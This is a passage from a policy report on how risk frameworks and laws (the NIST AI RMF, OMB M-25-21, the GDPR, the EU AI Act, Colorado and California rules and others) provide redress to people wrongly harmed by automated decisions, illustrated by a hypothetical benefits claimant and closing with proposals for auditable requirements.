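Manage 4.3 is the part of the framework closest to proactive outreach. The Playbook suggests keeping a database of reported errors, including their dates, severity and the organisation's responses, and another of system changes and the reasons for them. Together with version histories, these records would help the agency establish when the fault began, but it would also need to have kept each claimant's score to identify who was affected.

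NIST adds that an account of an error can include how to distribute repairs to everyone affected. In software, a repair is usually a patch, so the agency could reasonably take this to mean installing the corrected code in all its offices. It would have to read the guidance more generously to include correcting Joan's file and repaying her. The agency could likewise interpret communicating errors to affected communities as posting a notice on its website, where few of the people it had suspended would see it.

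### What the framework leaves out

Joan's agency could satisfy all eight subcategories without fully compensating her. It could log her complaint, correct her score after eight months, repair the record matching and publish an account of the fault, and she would still owe the late fees. NIST sets no deadline for answering an appeal, and it does not ask for an independent reviewer, compensation or a search for affected people who never complained.

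Other subcategories come close to filling these gaps. Measure 1.3 involves independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, but they assess the system and its controls and do not decide appeals. Map 3.2 asks organisations to document the potential costs of AI errors, including non-financial costs. The agency could record that each wrongful suspension costs a claimant about $2,000, then decide to accept that risk. Under Manage 1.3, NIST lists accepting a risk as one of four possible responses, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it.

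Manage 1.4 then asks the organisation to document the risks that remain for end users and for organisations that acquire the system, but Joan is neither. The manage function also includes plans to "recover from" incidents, but NIST does not say whose recovery it means. The phrase most naturally means restoring a service, which an agency could do without repaying anyone.

These omissions matter in practice. Attendees at NIST's monitoring workshops in 2025 were still asking who is responsible for remediating incidents, more than two years after NIST published the framework.

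### Consultation and flexibility

NIST consulted on the text through a concept paper in December 2021 and two drafts in 2022, each with a workshop (NIST, 2021). Commenters included civil liberties groups and company representatives such as ITI, a trade association for large technology firms.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) criticised NIST's approach in 2022 because it had organisations merely consult affected communities. The final text largely supports this criticism. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation that created the risk decides whether to consult the people exposed to it. Elsewhere NIST writes that engagement with communities may vary with the system's risk, the makeup of the internal team and the organisation's policies. The right to appeal in Measure 3.3 goes further than consultation,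 but organisations can choose whether to adopt it.

There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because NIST designed the framework for any use of AI by organisations of every size and sector. A one-week deadline might be far too slow for a hospital's sepsis alert and needlessly strict for a film recommendation. A small charity could not easily pay for an independent reviewer. Since the framework is voluntary, a long list of costly duties might also lead organisations to ignore all of it, including the parts on monitoring and incident response that would have helped Joan.

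Those arguments support letting organisations choose different deadlines and remedies, but they are much weaker reasons to let an organisation have none. NIST already expects each organisation to set and document its own risk tolerance. It could treat deadlines the same way, so the hospital and the charity would each set one that suited them. The objection about discouraging adoption is harder to answer, because it depends on how many organisations would drop the framework if it became more demanding, and NIST cannot make them keep using it.

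### How Oregon turned the text into a rule

An organisation can also adopt the framework's general language and add a more specific rule of its own. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), part of the state's responsible AI use policy, did this in June 2026. It applies to AI systems the state built or configured for itself, and links its requirements to Govern 5.1 and 5.2 and Manage 4.1 and 4.2.

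Oregon says these systems should measure satisfaction at each use and let state employees and the public give feedback that a human reviews. The recommended form has a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and anyone who chooses thumbs down can mark the output as wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other, describe the problem and attach a screenshot. The system's owner, or someone the owner appoints, regularly reviews the comments and sorts them by severity.

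The owner of a system should be able to say, before continuing to use it, that a human will see any report of a wrong answer and that "repeated issues will change the system". This is a better test than asking whether a feedback policy exists, because an auditor could check it by submitting ten reports of the same invented error, then seeing who read them and what happened next.

Most of Oregon's policy uses "should", but for higher-risk uses the user "must" be able to pass a problem to a human for review and response, depending on the use case. Oregon was still developing further requirements for those uses when it published the policy. The existing text sets no deadline and does not mention compensation.

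Oregon's policy would also do little for someone in Joan's position. She would never see a thumbs-down button, because the fraud score appears on a caseworker's screen. If she did find the form, staff might be unable to connect her comment to her file, because giving an email address is optional and the recommended fields do not include a case number. A promise to act on repeated problems may not help a person whose error is unusual. Oregon did not link the policy to the two subcategories that would have helped her most, Measure 3.3, on appeals, and Manage 4.3, on telling communities about errors.

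Even so, the policy suits a public chatbot fairly well. Jake Moffatt, who got wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot, could have used such a form to submit his screenshot. The airline could then have corrected the advice before another customer relied on it, though Moffatt would still have needed another way to get his money back.

### Redress in other frameworks

In July 2024, NIST published its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which adapts the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. It suggests that policies on user feedback include thorough instructions and "any mechanisms for recourse". The word "any" makes this a weak suggestion, since an organisation with no such mechanisms would have nothing to include. The profile also suggests telling people who may be affected about incidents, through resources such as the AI Incident Database,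 but a housing benefit claimant is unlikely to look there for news of their claim.

Some of the Profile's suggestions about records are more useful. The Profile suggests that organisations list the underlying models they use, with their versions, which would help a deployer work out when a provider's update caused a fault. It also suggests a policy on keeping test history, but an organisation could follow that and still delete the individual outputs that a lookback review needs.

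ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, the policies and processes it uses to govern AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. The standard's controls include a way for people to report adverse impacts and a plan for telling users about incidents, but an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

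The standard also requires an organisation that breaks one of its requirements to correct the problem and deal with the consequences. That could help Joan if her agency's own policy promised to repay people it had wrongly suspended, because an auditor could then treat a failure to pay as a breach. Without such a promise, the agency could probably keep its certificate without repaying her late fees.

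The OECD's due diligence guidance for companies is much stronger on remedy, which is the last of its six steps. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. The remedy should be in proportion to the damage and, where possible, return people to the position they would have been in without the harm. If a company is only linked to the harm through a business partner, the OECD expects it to use its influence but not necessarily to provide the remedy itself.

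This distinction could matter a lot in AI supply chains. The company that sold Joan's agency its software might say it was only linked to her suspension, because the agency chose to stop paying people based on a score. The agency could reply that the company's faulty code contributed directly. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines run national contact points, which can hear complaints about companies and offer mediation but generally cannot order anyone to pay.

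HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024, is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its four parts are an analysis of the context, engagement with affected people, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan that includes access to remedies. Assessors also consider how reversible a harm would be, which would highlight the difference between a late payment and the loss of Joan's flat. HUDERIA is guidance and is not legally binding.

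| Framework | Complaints and appeals | Remedy for the person harmed | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Feedback, appeal and override | None specified | None required |
| Generative AI Profile | User feedback, with any recourse that exists | None specified | None required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Reports of adverse impacts | Only what the organisation's own requirements provide | Certification audits, if the organisation seeks them |
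| OECD due diligence guidance | Complaint procedures as part of remedy | Restoration where possible, in proportion to the harm | Complaints to a national contact point |
| HUDERIA | Engagement with affected people | Access to remedies, as part of the mitigation plan | None required |

None of the five frameworks sets a deadline for answering a complaint. They could work well together, since the OECD describes the remedy a person should receive and ISO/IEC 42001 offers a way to audit whether an organisation keeps its promises. An agency could write the OECD's standard of remedy into its policy and ask a certifier to check that the agency pays.

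### The revision of the AI RMF

NIST is revising the framework, but its main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, offers only version 1.0 for download and does not list a draft of the next version. Some vendors' websites describe newer versions that NIST's pages do not confirm. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

The July 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. None of the eight subcategories on wrong outputs mentions these subjects. The instruction applies most obviously to Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce.

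The Playbook is more exposed to deletions. Under Govern 5.1, NIST suggests checking that feedback comes from the whole population of intended users, including historically excluded groups, people with disabilities, older people and those with poor internet access. An editor could delete that suggestion as a reference to inclusion. This would weaken the guidance on redress, because people who struggle with forms and websites are among the least likely to complain. NIST has not published a draft, so nobody outside it can tell whether the redress text will change.

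Changes to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) should at least be easy to trace, because the agency committed to recording each one in a table with its date and a description. A minor revision would become version 1.1, and a major one would change the first number. NIST also expected to review the framework by 2028 with formal input from the AI community, which could then propose deadlines or remedies.

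In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on managing AI incidents, including harm from malfunctions and unintended actions. The bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). It lists several areas for future work, including updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying how developers, deployers and users divide responsibility. Clearer responsibilities would help someone like Joan find out which company should answer her, but the list does not include remedies for people harmed.

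## Which laws and government rules make redress compulsory?

An organisation can drop a voluntary framework whenever it likes, so people in Joan Hartley's position are safer if a law gives them a claim. Several laws now do this for automated decisions, but most cover only part of what she lost. European data protection law goes furthest because it combines a right to have wrong data corrected with a right to compensation. US federal rules and the newer state laws mainly offer human review. The EU's new product liability rules can provide compensation for an injury or a damaged home, but not for missing rent money. None of the laws and rules below expressly requires an organisation to search for victims who never complained.

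| Instrument | Who must act | Trigger | What a person can obtain | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Human review and appeal, "when appropriate" | The agencies and the White House budget office | In force; compliance was due by 3 April 2026 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Most federal departments | Software makes or supports a decision about someone | An explanation and details of existing appeal routes | Treasury Board | In force |
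| GDPR Article 16 (EU) | Organisations that control personal data | The data are inaccurate | Correction, normally within a month | Data protection authorities and courts | In force |
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | The same | A significant decision is fully automated | Human intervention and a chance to contest | The same | In force |
| AI Act duties on correction, monitoring and incidents (EU) | Mainly providers of high-risk AI | A breach of the Act or a serious incident | Nothing directly | Market surveillance authorities | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
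| AI Act Article 85 (EU) | Market surveillance authorities | Someone suspects a breach | A complaint the authority must take into account | The same | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 86 (EU) | Deployers of listed high-risk AI | A decision harms someone's health, safety or rights | An explanation | The same | Little effect before December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Manufacturers, importers and some others | A defective product causes listed kinds of damage | Compensation | Courts | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
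| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Organisations that control personal data | A significant decision lacks meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Data protection regulator and courts | Main provisions in force |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Developers and deployers | Technology materially influences an important decision | Notice and human review | State attorney general only | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
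| Automated decision rules (California) | Larger businesses | Technology replaces human judgement in an important decision | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general | Compliance due from 1 January 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments that ratify it | AI leads to a human rights violation | Remedies under national law | A conference of the parties reviews it | Takes effect only after five ratifications |

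### The US federal government

OMB, the White House budget office, sets the rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's rights, health or access to housing. A system can be high-impact even if a caseworker makes the final decision. OMB also presumes that some uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services and deciding whether someone keeps a benefit. If a federal agency used Joan's fraud score, the strictest rules would therefore apply by default.

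Agencies that use high-impact AI must, at a minimum, test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and collect feedback from users and the public. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or its setting, which covers most causes of drift.

The redress provision requires agencies to give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". OMB does not define "timely" or explain when an appeal would be inappropriate. An agency may extend its existing appeal process, which is simpler for claimants than a separate process for AI but keeps any faults that process has. None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell Joan that software scored her, pay her late fees or look for other people with the same problem.

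M-25-21 has much stricter evidence requirements than NIST's voluntary framework. Agencies must document that they follow the practices, report to OMB on request, and safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Each impact assessment needs two things that an auditor could ask to see: comments from an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system, and a signature from the official who accepts the risk.

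These requirements have several exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can. The intelligence agencies are exempt altogether.

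OMB's definition of AI leaves a larger gap because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging would fall outside the memorandum even if a US federal agency ran it. Michigan's fraud system would also fall outside it, both because it was rule-based and because a state ran it.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported what it found in *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Some had finished, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified systems or still had requirements to meet, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

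Once an agency decides that a system is no longer high-impact, the requirements stop applying to it, so the reasons for the decision matter. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants at a national laboratory this way. The change may well be right, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

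Hiring is a harder case. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening in federal jobs is high-impact. However, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel agency said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. The two positions are formally compatible because the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. But software that ranks an applicant 300th does more than support the evaluation if the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications.

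The Federation of American Scientists argues that leaving so much to each agency makes consistent implementation harder. Outsiders can still check some of these choices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to list their uses of AI every year and provide information about waivers. M-25-21 also requires them to publish a summary each time they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact.

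An appeal also depends on the agency keeping the disputed output. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether an AI output is an official record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it to make a decision. An agency may destroy "intermediary" records once it has created the next record. If an agency classified Joan's score as intermediary, it could delete the score after writing her suspension letter, and a reviewer could no longer see it. Other retention rules may require the agency to keep the score longer.

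### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases a federal department's duties on the harm its system could do. The department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, from level I for minor effects that are easy to reverse to level IV for very serious, irreversible effects. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. If Joan's agency were a Canadian department that had placed its system at level III, it would not have been allowed to stop her rent money based on a score alone.

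The directive covers both rule-based and learned systems, including those that only assist an official, so it has neither of the main gaps in the US definition. Departments must also explain decisions, monitor outcomes and publish their assessments. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a study of 135 countries, names Canada's government as one of the few that disclose their own use of such systems.

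The duty on recourse is weaker. A department must tell people about any ways to challenge the decision, but those come from other laws. If the law on a benefit provides no appeal, the directive does not create one, and the person may have to ask a court to review the decision. The directive does not provide compensation either. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that issued the directive, can act against a department that ignores it.

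### Correction and compensation under the GDPR

Suppose Joan lived in an EU country. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public agencies as well as companies, and Article 16 would let her demand that the agency correct inaccurate data about her. The agency would normally have a month to respond, or up to three for a complicated request. It would also have to pass the correction on to other offices that had received the data, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. Joan might need to send only a letter and a payslip to get the warehouse wages removed from her file and from the other offices' copies.

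Correcting the score itself is less straightforward. If the stranger's wages raised it, the agency has an obvious reason to recalculate it after removing them. But if her data were right and the score reflected a general pattern among claimants, there might be no inaccurate fact to correct.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A company that makes such a decision under a contract, or with the person's consent, must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a national law that authorises the automated decision. That law must include suitable safeguards, but the GDPR leaves the details to national lawmakers.

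#### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The word "solely" created a loophole when one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, not SCHUFA. The bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so the applicant could not get a full explanation from either company.

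In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A company that calculated fraud scores for Joan's agency as a service could therefore owe her the Article 22 safeguards directly. A company that only sold the agency software to run on the agency's own computers probably would not, since the agency would control the data.

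The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned explanations. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know, in understandable terms, which of their data the company had used and how. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could. This kind of contrastive explanation would have shown Joan the warehouse wages.

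Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court said a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under that ruling, an independent authority or court would have had to examine Idaho's trade secret claim before the state could use it to refuse an explanation.

#### Getting money under the GDPR

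Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. Joan would have to prove the breach, her loss and the link between them. The Court of Justice has ruled that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Her late fees and loan interest would count as financial loss, and benefit law would separately entitle her to the $1,800 in missed payments. The agency could avoid paying compensation only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

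A data protection authority can order a correction or impose a fine but generally cannot award damages, so Joan might have to go to court to recover a few hundred dollars. Suing for that amount is poor value for one person, which is why the collective actions described earlier matter.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. People would still have the right to contest the decision.

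### The AI Act after the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more than the individual decisions made with them. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the Act must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell its deployers. The provider must also monitor the system after launch.

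The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. They usually have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two in the most widespread cases. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a fault that wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits could qualify. The Act does not require the provider to write to the people affected.

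Two articles give rights to individuals. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it does not have to decide the person's case or award money. Article 86 lets someone affected by a high-risk system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, which is its main advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR. Joan could use the explanation as evidence in an appeal, but Article 86 does not give her a right to appeal.

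The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay them, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not cover Articles 85 and 86, but it does cover the definition of high-risk AI that Article 86 depends on, so Article 86 probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

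The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Public authorities, however, must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If an EU benefits agency left its old software alone, claimants might wait almost four more years for these protections.

### Product liability for software

The new Product Liability Directive is the strongest of these laws on payment, but only for certain losses. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defect, even if they were not careless. EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older software stays under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software, though substantially modifying it could bring it under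 the new directive.

In the earlier hospital example, where a voice-to-text update made another company's sepsis scores unreliable, an injured patient could sue both companies, and either could be liable for the full amount. The voice-to-text company could not avoid liability by arguing that its software worked when the hospital bought it, because manufacturers remain responsible for defects in updates they control.

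The patient would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose them, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

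The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss or corruption of personal files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It therefore excludes Joan's missed rent, late fees and interest, and the loss to someone refused a job or a flat because of a chatbot's false statement. If losing her benefit had made Joan clinically depressed, she might have a claim for that harm, but she would need to trace it to a defect in the software rather than to the agency's decision to act on a score alone.

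The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped with some of the excluded losses by making it easier to sue over AI under national laws on fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. People with financial losses must rely on the GDPR or on national law, where they often have to prove fault without the help the directive would have given.

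### The UK, Colorado and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's copy of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act keeps most of the earlier redress. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them make their case, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result.

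Since June 2026, UK organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about how they handle personal data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. They must then investigate and report the outcome without undue delay. The 30-day limit is one of the few complaint-handling deadlines in these laws, but it covers only the acknowledgement.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The Act would have let people correct the data behind a harmful decision and appeal to a human. Lawmakers had already postponed its start from February to June 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law, SB 26-189, applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge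 by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law keeps notice, record-keeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. It drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Someone refused a human review therefore can't sue under this law.

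California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses already using the technology for important decisions, including those on jobs, housing and loans, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give notice in advance, explain the technology's role on request and let people opt out. For some decisions, a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, which gives companies a reason to build an appeal process. The rules cover only businesses, and only those above a certain size, so they would not apply to a public benefits agency.

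Federal law could override state law and remove some of these rights, which is called pre-emption. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. But it can influence state lawmakers, and Goodwin lists the administration's efforts among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its law.

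### How much human involvement removes the duty

Many of these rights depend on how large a part the software played. The table applies six rules to three versions of Joan's case, ignoring whether each rule covers her kind of agency. The answers come from a plain reading of the rules, and courts might read them differently.

| Rule | Software suspends her by itself | Caseworker approves every flag without checking | Caseworker investigates, then decides |
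|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| US M-25-21 | Covered | Covered | Only if the score is still a principal basis |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered | Only if the score materially influences the result |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not |
| UK Act | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not |
| California's rules | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not |

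Most disputes are likely to arise in the middle column, because an agency can easily claim that its caseworkers check each flag. Override records would help to test that claim. If caseworkers approved 1,990 of 2,000 flags in an average of 40 seconds each, the agency would struggle to argue that they had investigated them.

The exclusions in the last column are sensible because a person who has already had a careful human decision has less need of another. But a careful caseworker can still rely on a wrong wage record. Joan could then use Article 16 of the GDPR to correct the record, even though Article 22 no longer helped her.

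### How many countries provide redress

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, could spread these rights further. Governments that ratify it must make sure people have accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate their human rights, along with enough information to contest a decision. Countries outside Europe can join. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, so Joan's rights would still depend on national law.

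Adams and colleagues provide the best available count of national rules. They looked for laws, policies and guidelines on responsible AI in 135 countries, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. In 58 countries (43%), at least one of these covered access to redress. They found government action on redress in only 33 countries (24%). Some of those 33 had no law, policy or guideline covering redress, so more than 25 of the 58 countries that had one showed no sign of acting on it.

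| Region | Countries assessed | With a policy or law on redress | With government action on redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Africa | 39 | 13 | 5 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Middle East | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Northern America | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Caribbean | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Europe's lead comes largely from a few shared laws. The index counted the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as evidence of redress in all 21 EU countries it assessed, more than a third of the 58. At the time, the AI Act's right to an explanation did not yet apply.

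Some of the more specific rights are in poorer countries. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions and request human intervention. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 digital code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Both provisions resemble Article 22 of the GDPR.

Even the lower figure of 33 countries probably overstates how widely people can get redress. The index counts a working group or a training course as government action, and courses and workshops were among the most common activities across all its topics. The researchers relied on public evidence and did not count how many people had complained, won or received money. They found that only 24 of the 135 countries required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems. In the others, a person may have the right to contest an automated decision but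 never learn that software was involved.

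## How could a risk framework require redress in a way that can be checked?

An auditor can check a requirement if evidence would settle whether the organisation met it. "Provide timely appeals" is too vague, because people will disagree about what counts as timely. An auditor could use the dates in a log to check a more specific requirement, such as "Decide every appeal within ten working days, and restart payment on day eleven if there is no decision."

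*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on how cities should govern AI, describes a way to turn general rights into specific rules. Each right gives the city a duty, and each duty requires a record. Mushkani ties each record to a decision it can affect, an office responsible for it, an event that triggers action, and a remedy. At Joan Hartley's agency, the record could be the appeals log. If too many decisions were late, a named official would have to pause automatic suspensions until staff caught up.

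### What appeals miss in 100,000 cases

Rules about appeals are not enough. A hypothetical benefits system decides 100,000 cases a year and wrongly refuses or stops payment in 3% of them. If 10% of the 3,000 people wronged appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 240 decisions and leave 2,760 uncorrected.

Suppose the system drifts and its error rate doubles. If people appeal and win at the same rates as before, appeals correct 480 wrong decisions and leave 5,520 uncorrected. The overturn rate is still 80%, and appeals still correct 8% of all errors, so a manager could not detect the drift from either figure. The number of appeals doubles, but the manager could attribute that to a better appeal form.

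A random audit is more likely to reveal the doubled error rate. Each quarter, staff fully investigate 500 of the 25,000 cases. They should find about 15 wrong decisions at the usual error rate and 30 at the doubled rate. If 24 or more errors trigger a lookback review, one audit has an 89% chance of detecting the doubled rate and about a 2% chance of a false alarm. At $300 a case, the audits cost $600,000 a year.

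Suppose the drift begins on 1 January and the first audit detects it at the end of March. The agency restores the old version of the system, which brings the error rate back to 3%. It then searches the first quarter's cases and finds 80% of the wronged people who have not already won an appeal.

| | No drift, appeals only | Drift, appeals only | Drift, with audit and lookback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in the year | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,750 |
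| Corrected on appeal | 240 | 480 | 300 |
| Corrected by the lookback | 0 | 0 | 1,104 |
| Left uncorrected | 2,760 | 5,520 | 2,346 |

The audits also correct a few dozen errors directly, which the table leaves out, but most of their value comes from triggering the lookback and stopping the drift nine months early.

Of the 2,346 people still without redress, 2,070 received their wrong decisions after March, when the system had returned to its usual error rate. A trigger that responds only to a rise in errors would never help them. A framework therefore also needs a ceiling on the estimated number of uncorrected errors, whatever their cause. Staying under that ceiling could be expensive, because ordinary errors may have no common fault to search for, so the agency might have to recheck every refusal.

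### Requirements for each stage

| Stage | Requirement | Evidence | How an organisation could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Name an official responsible for redress and give them a budget | Signed appointment and a budget based on expected errors | Appoint someone who cannot stop the system, or budget only for expected appeals |
| Design | Log each output with its inputs, system version and the action that followed | Past cases, chosen by the auditor, that staff can reconstruct | Fill in missing entries before the audit |
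| Release | Do not launch until test appeals have run from complaint to payment | Dated records of each test, including the payment | Tell staff which appeals are tests |
| Operation | Meet appeal deadlines, audit random cases and start a lookback at a set threshold | Appeals log, audit results and the start date of each lookback | Record appeals as "enquiries", or raise the threshold |
| Retirement | Keep records and accept claims for a fixed period after switching the system off | A funded archive and a claims address that answers | Keep files that no remaining software can read |

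An auditor can detect much of this. At the planning stage, the budget should reflect the estimated number of wrong decisions. If each one costs a person $2,000, as Joan's did, 3,000 wrong decisions cost $6 million, while a budget for 240 successful appeals would be $480,000. The auditor can test the official's authority by asking for a drill in which the official switches the system off.

Under Mushkani's proposal, a city could not move from design to buying or building a system without a defined route to recourse. Logs matter at this stage because staff leave. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an outside assessment on two systems, both of which had lost knowledge as their teams changed. One, a tool for allocating housing assistance, had been worked on by three successive teams. To prevent backdating, the agency could send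 an outside body a daily digital fingerprint of its log, a short code calculated from the contents. Any later change to the log would produce a different code.

Before release, an auditor could invent claimants, plant errors in their files, and submit appeals for them by phone, post and website. Staff would not know which appeals were tests. If all 20 test appeals succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. About 60 successes in a row would lower that limit to 5%. Some tests should require a correction from the provider, since complaints are most likely to stall at that step.

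Once the system is in use, an organisation can most easily meet a deadline by recording a later start date than the true one. An auditor can check for this by phoning a sample of claimants and comparing their accounts with the log. The organisation should publish its lookback threshold before launch and let only someone outside the project change it. Mushkani lists drift, wider use of the system and clusters of complaints among the events that should prompt a fresh review, but leaves cities to set the numerical thresholds.

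An AI system's retirement is easy to neglect because the project team has usually moved on by then. Some errors come to light years later, so the period for claims should be long enough to cover them. Keeping personal files that long creates a privacy risk, so the archive should hold only what a reviewer would need to decide a claim.

Kim and colleagues recommend grading both an organisation's process and its outcomes, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For appeals, the process grade would cover whether there is a trained reviewer, and the outcome grade would cover how many wrong decisions the agency corrects. The researchers collected no outcome data in their two trials, so outcome grading is largely untested.

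### What an appeal should include

Mushkani proposes four tiers of recourse:
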